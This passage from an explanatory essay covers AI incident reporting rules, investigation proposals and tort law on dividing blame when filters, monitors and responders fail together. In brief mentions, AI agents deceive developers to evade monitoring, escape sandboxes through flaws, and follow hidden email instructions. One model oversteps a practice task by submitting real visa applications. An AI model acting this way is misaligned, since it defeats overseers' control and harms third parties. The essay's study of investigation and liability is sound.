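But leaving the percentages out of an inquiry's report would not be enough to protect witnesses. Anyone who reads that the leak could happen only if the filter failed along with either the monitor or the responder can calculate the Shapley shares in a few minutes. The evidence that staff give, such as the admission about the pager, needs protection. An inquiry can then publish the minimal repairs, which a company needs for prevention, and leave a court to establish the facts it needs to divide the cost.

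### What AI incident rules ask about causes

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. The provider must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It usually has 15 days to report after learning of the incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that leads to harm "directly or indirectly", so the system does not have to be the immediate cause.

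This causal link concerns the AI system as a whole, and a provider can establish it without knowing which safeguard failed. The provider must then investigate. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes before it informs the authorities. This restriction helps keep counterfactual replay possible, because a provider that immediately retrains a model or patches its filter may destroy the only version on which anyone could test the original failure.

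The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, calls for more detail about the most capable models. A report should include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. The analysis has to describe the model's outputs that led to the incident, the factors that contributed to them, and any failures or circumventions of the developer's safeguards. These items are close to a list of the variables in a causal model, but the Code gives no test for deciding which failures to count. A developer that used the but-for test on the leak could report the filter's failure and honestly leave out the other two.

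California's SB 53 requires much less. A developer of frontier models (the most capable ones) has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but the law does not require a causal analysis. Most categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. One covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

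Zaheed Kara's policy brief for the research organisation GovAI, GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), uses the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident to show the gaps. California officials said that the incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU rules do not require an independent investigation, nor do they require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. The brief makes seven recommendations:

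1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of tracing an action to a particular agent.
5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Try out safe harbours, which would protect developers that report early and candidly.
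7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure the industry learns the lessons.

For a causal finding, the most important recommendation in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) is the one on data, because missing records limit every method. The paper points to aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting collects extensive data on accidents and near misses. It divides the possible causes of an agent's behaviour into three groups: features of the system, such as dangerous material in the training data; the context, such as malicious instructions hidden in an email; and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, it recommends keeping activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and giving investigators access to the system.

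For joint failures, investigators also need records of the state of every safeguard that was never called on to act. An agent's activity log would show that the file left and that no alarm sounded, but not that the pager was off, since nothing ever tested it. Such records could help to settle whether OpenAI's responders would have stopped the July run.

Near misses can supply some of this evidence before anyone suffers harm. If the filter stops a file while the pager is off, there is no leak to investigate, but a review could still find that the pager was off. Reports of near misses also show how often each safeguard fails, which an investigator needs to know to estimate how much a repair would help.

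The case for independence is equally strong, but an independent investigator of a joint failure also needs authority to examine every safeguard, because the finding about one depends on the state of the others. The outside investigators in the OpenAI case were unpaid, according to Redwood Research, but that could not make up for their lack of permission to examine the safeguards.

### Questions for an AI investigation

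In July 2026, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate AI agents that act against human intent. By then it had documented 44 incidents at several large developers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that the proposal has two parts. The first covers the misbehaviour itself:

- Which models took part, and under what conditions?
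- Which safeguards were active?
- How did the agent's reasoning change during the incident?
- Did it try to deceive people, and did several copies of the model collude?
- Would it have done something worse under other circumstances?

In the second part, on root causes, investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it appeared suddenly, and whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address its cause.

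Several of these questions correspond to parts of a causal model. Which safeguards were active determines the values of the model's variables. Whether an agent would have done something worse bears on whether it would have tried another route if the first had been closed. The question about countermeasures is whether the proposed repairs include a set that would have been enough to prevent the incident.

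METR wants investigators to be able to run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. For deeper investigations, it suggests removing parts of the training data and observing how the model's behaviour changes. This would intervene on D, the variable for the agents' disposition to break rules in the model of the July incident. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months and suggests publishing basic facts sooner. Most of METR's questions are about the agent, so an inquiry would also need to ask about responders, who can fail too.

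In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which uses the government's term "super intelligence" (SI) for advanced AI. It sets out ten voluntary practices, from designing technical controls to sharing information publicly. Several would give investigators evidence about safeguards where they otherwise have to guess. Drills show how often responders act on an alarm, and a written policy that links defined scenarios to intended responses shows what responders should have done during an incident.

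The practices also set a norm that developers should design security with the expectation that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". A company that follows them cannot easily treat an agent's escape through a software flaw as an abnormal event that nobody could have planned for. This makes it harder to omit a failed isolated environment from the list of causes.

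The definition of an SI control incident excludes some safeguard failures. It requires the agent to take significant "uninstructed" actions. NIST, NSA and CISA count actions that result from an attacker's hidden instructions as instructed, and do not treat them as the primary cause of such an incident. Suppose that an email tricks the agent into sending the customer file, and the filter, the monitor and the responder all fail. The safeguards failed in the same way as when the agent acted by itself, but the leak is not a control incident. If half of the attempts came from attackers, a company that recorded only control incidents would lose half of its evidence about the filter.

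Federal incident reporting may soon no longer be voluntary. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy did not load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them. The White House's new task force on AI then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and asked a senior defence official to design the process.

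Nobody has yet settled how to divide responsibility among the companies involved. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users as subjects for future work. If a court hears a case about a joint failure before that work is finished, it will have to rely on general rules of liability.

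### How courts treat several sufficient causes

Courts usually begin with the but-for test and make exceptions when it would excuse everyone. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value*, collect examples from the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. In one, Rosaria and Vincenzo each fail to put out a campfire. The fires merge and destroy a hunting lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Under the Restatement, each camper's negligence is a factual cause.

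The exception may be too narrow for safeguards. The Florida District Court of Appeal (1992) quoted an earlier decision limiting the exception to cases where each cause "could have alone produced" the injury. The monitor's failure could not have produced the leak alone, because the leak also required the filter to fail. Under a literal reading, the but-for test would therefore still protect the monitor's supplier.

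The Restatement calls this situation multiple sufficient causal sets. In its example, three people negligently lean on Paul's car at the top of a mountain, and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them could have moved it, but one alone could not. Each is still a factual cause because each was necessary to a sufficient set, as in Richard Wright's NESS test. The three reviewers who all approved a risky action when two approvals were enough are in the same legal position.

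Sometimes one party's contribution was enough alone to produce the harm, while another party's smaller contribution would have been enough only together with part of the larger one. The Restatement leaves future courts to decide whether the smaller contribution is a cause. The versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition also differ on this, as they did on the smaller of Halpern's two polluters.

### The protective vest

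In *Sanders v. American Body Armor and Equip* (1995), decided by the Florida District Court of Appeal, the safeguard was a protective vest. Warren Sanders, a police officer in Jacksonville, was wearing it when he was shot fifteen times during an undercover investigation. Two of the wounds, received a split second apart, were fatal. One bullet entered the side of his chest, where the vest's front and back panels met without overlapping. The other hit his abdomen, below the vest. An assailant fired one of these two bullets, and a fellow officer accidentally hit Sanders with the other.

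Dyrkolbotn says the vest malfunctioned, but it met the specifications that the Sheriff's Office had given the manufacturer. Vests with overlapping panels were available, but the office had chosen a style without the overlap. The family claimed that the manufacturer should have warned about the gap. A jury agreed, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, partly because Sanders would have died from the abdominal wound anyway.

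We can write the death as

death = (chest bullet AND gap) OR abdominal bullet.

This case has the same structure as the file with two ways out. The gap was not a but-for cause, because closing it would have left the other route open. Under the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, the gap is part of a joint cause with the abdominal bullet.

The appeal court rejected the trial judge's reasoning about causation. It called the two bullets concurrent causes of a single injury and quoted a leading textbook's example, in which A stabs C while B fractures C's skull. If each attacker could avoid liability by blaming the other, nobody would be liable. The timing helped the family, since a long interval between the bullets might have made this a case of preemption.

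The manufacturer still won, because the Florida District Court of Appeal held that the gap was open and obvious, so the law required no warning. The second bullet was not the reason it won. By the same reasoning, a company that sells an email filter could not escape liability just because the agent also had an upload route. But a buyer that deliberately chose a filter that obviously covered only email might not be able to complain that nobody had warned it about uploads.

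### Holding each party liable for everything

Once several parties are liable for one indivisible injury, joint and several liability lets the victim claim the full amount from any of them. The court can award compensation without choosing a main cause or calculating each party's share. The party that pays may then claim contributions from the others.

The *Sanders* opinion relies on a 1987 decision by the Florida Supreme Court, *Walt Disney World v. Wood*. A woman was hurt on a Disney ride when her fiancé drove his car into hers. The jury put 14% of the fault on her, 85% on him and 1% on Disney. Under joint and several liability, Disney had to pay 86% of the damages, all but her own share. Florida has since largely abolished the rule, and other states have restricted it.

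Suppose the leak costs customers $900,000, and the filter, the monitor and the responder come from three separate companies, all of them liable. The customers can collect the whole sum from the monitor's supplier. If a court then uses the Shapley value, that supplier can recover $600,000 from the filter's supplier and $150,000 from the responder's employer. If the filter's supplier is bankrupt, the monitor's supplier may have to absorb much of the $600,000. Letting customers collect everything from one company protects them by moving the risk of a bankruptcy to the liable companies, even one with a small share.

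The EU's new Product Liability Directive also uses joint and several liability. It applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage, and the causal link between them. But a court will presume the causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with the defect. It can also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely.

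Defendants can rebut these presumptions, and the directive does not define causation. The monitor's supplier might therefore argue that the dead pager disproves the causal link, since the leak would have happened anyway. Another provision weakens this argument by stating that a third party's act or omission does not reduce a company's liability if the company's defective product also caused the damage. National courts must still decide whether the monitor's defect did cause it, and they would need something like the Restatement's sufficient sets to do so properly.

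The directive would probably not cover the leak itself. It provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property and the loss or corruption of personal data, but under its preamble, breaches of privacy should not by themselves trigger liability. Hugging Face could not claim under it either, because only natural persons can. The directive fits a case such as a medical AI system whose filter and monitor both miss a dangerous dose.

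### Dividing the bill

The directive leaves claims between the liable parties to national law, which often gives judges little guidance. The Principles of European Tort Law, a set of proposals by legal scholars, presume equal shares among contributors when none of them caused the whole damage or any part that a court can determine. For the leak, each contributor would arguably bear a third.

Ferey and Dehez argue for the Shapley value instead. Their pollution example has the same structure as the leak. Three firms release 50, 30 and 30 units of a chemical into a pond, and anything above 75 kills the salmon. The first firm is the only but-for cause, but its release would not have killed the salmon without at least one of the others. If only but-for causes pay, the first firm bears the entire cost, which Ferey and Dehez consider hardly fair. The Shapley value assigns it 2/3 and the others 1/6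 each, the same shares as the filter, the monitor and the responder, respectively.

They connect the Shapley value's four mathematical conditions to legal principles. Efficiency, for instance, ensures that the victim receives the full damages and no more. Linearity, which they call additivity, matters when harms are separable. Suppose A and B destroy one fish farm, worth $100,000, and B and C destroy another, worth $60,000. A pays $50,000, B $80,000 and C $30,000, whether the court hears one case or two. Without linearity, the parties could gain by arguing over how to combine the claims.

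An asbestos example from Michael Green is a harder test. A plaintiff develops cancer after an exposure of 105 units, when 100 were enough, and each of 21 defendants supplied five. None is a but-for cause, and the Shapley value gives each 1/21. If a twenty-second defendant supplied a tenth of a unit, its share would be zero, because that amount could never bring a combination of the others up to 100. That seems right. But if there were only two defendants, one supplying 100 units and the other five, the second's share would also be zero, although five units gave each of the 21 defendants a share. This result depends on treating the larger exposure as all or nothing, and the Restatement leaves open whether to do so.

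The Shapley value does not show whether one failure preempted another, so a court has to decide that first. The Restatement's rule for multiple sufficient causes applies only to causes in operation when the harm occurs. If the responder would have acted only on an alarm, and no alarm came, a court could reasonably find that the responder's defect never came into operation and divide the cost equally between the filter and the monitor.

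Courts also care about how badly each party behaved. The Restatement recommends dividing damages first by causation and then by responsibility. In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, Ferey and Dehez (2016) argue that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to these two steps. In *How to Share Joint Liability*, Dehez and Ferey (2013) show that weighted Shapley values give divisions that no group of wrongdoers can object to, and that every such division comes from some set of weights.

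Those results apply to injuries that follow one another, not to overdetermination. In the weighted version, a party with a larger weight is more likely to come late in the order. If the harm needs every party, the last one completes it, so a larger weight brings a larger share. With the two campfires, the first fire completes the harm and the second adds nothing. If Vincenzo was twice as careless as Rosaria and gets twice the weight, he comes first only one time in three, so he pays 1/3 and she pays 2/3.

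The leak has a similar problem. If the responder, who knowingly left the pager off, is given twice the weight of the others, the responder's share stays at 1/6, while the monitor's rises from 1/6 to 1/4 and the filter's falls to 7/12. If the responder's weight is three times the others', the responder's share drops to 3/20, so a court that used these weights would assign the responder less responsibility for behaving worse.

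The court can avoid this by keeping the two steps separate. The ordinary Shapley value assigns 2/3 of the cost to the filter and 1/3 to the monitoring layer. The court can then divide the monitoring layer's third according to fault. If the responder was twice as culpable as the monitor's supplier, the responder's share is 2/9 of the total and the supplier's is 1/9. On a loss of $900,000, the responder's employer pays $200,000, the monitor's supplier $100,000 and the filter's supplier $600,000.
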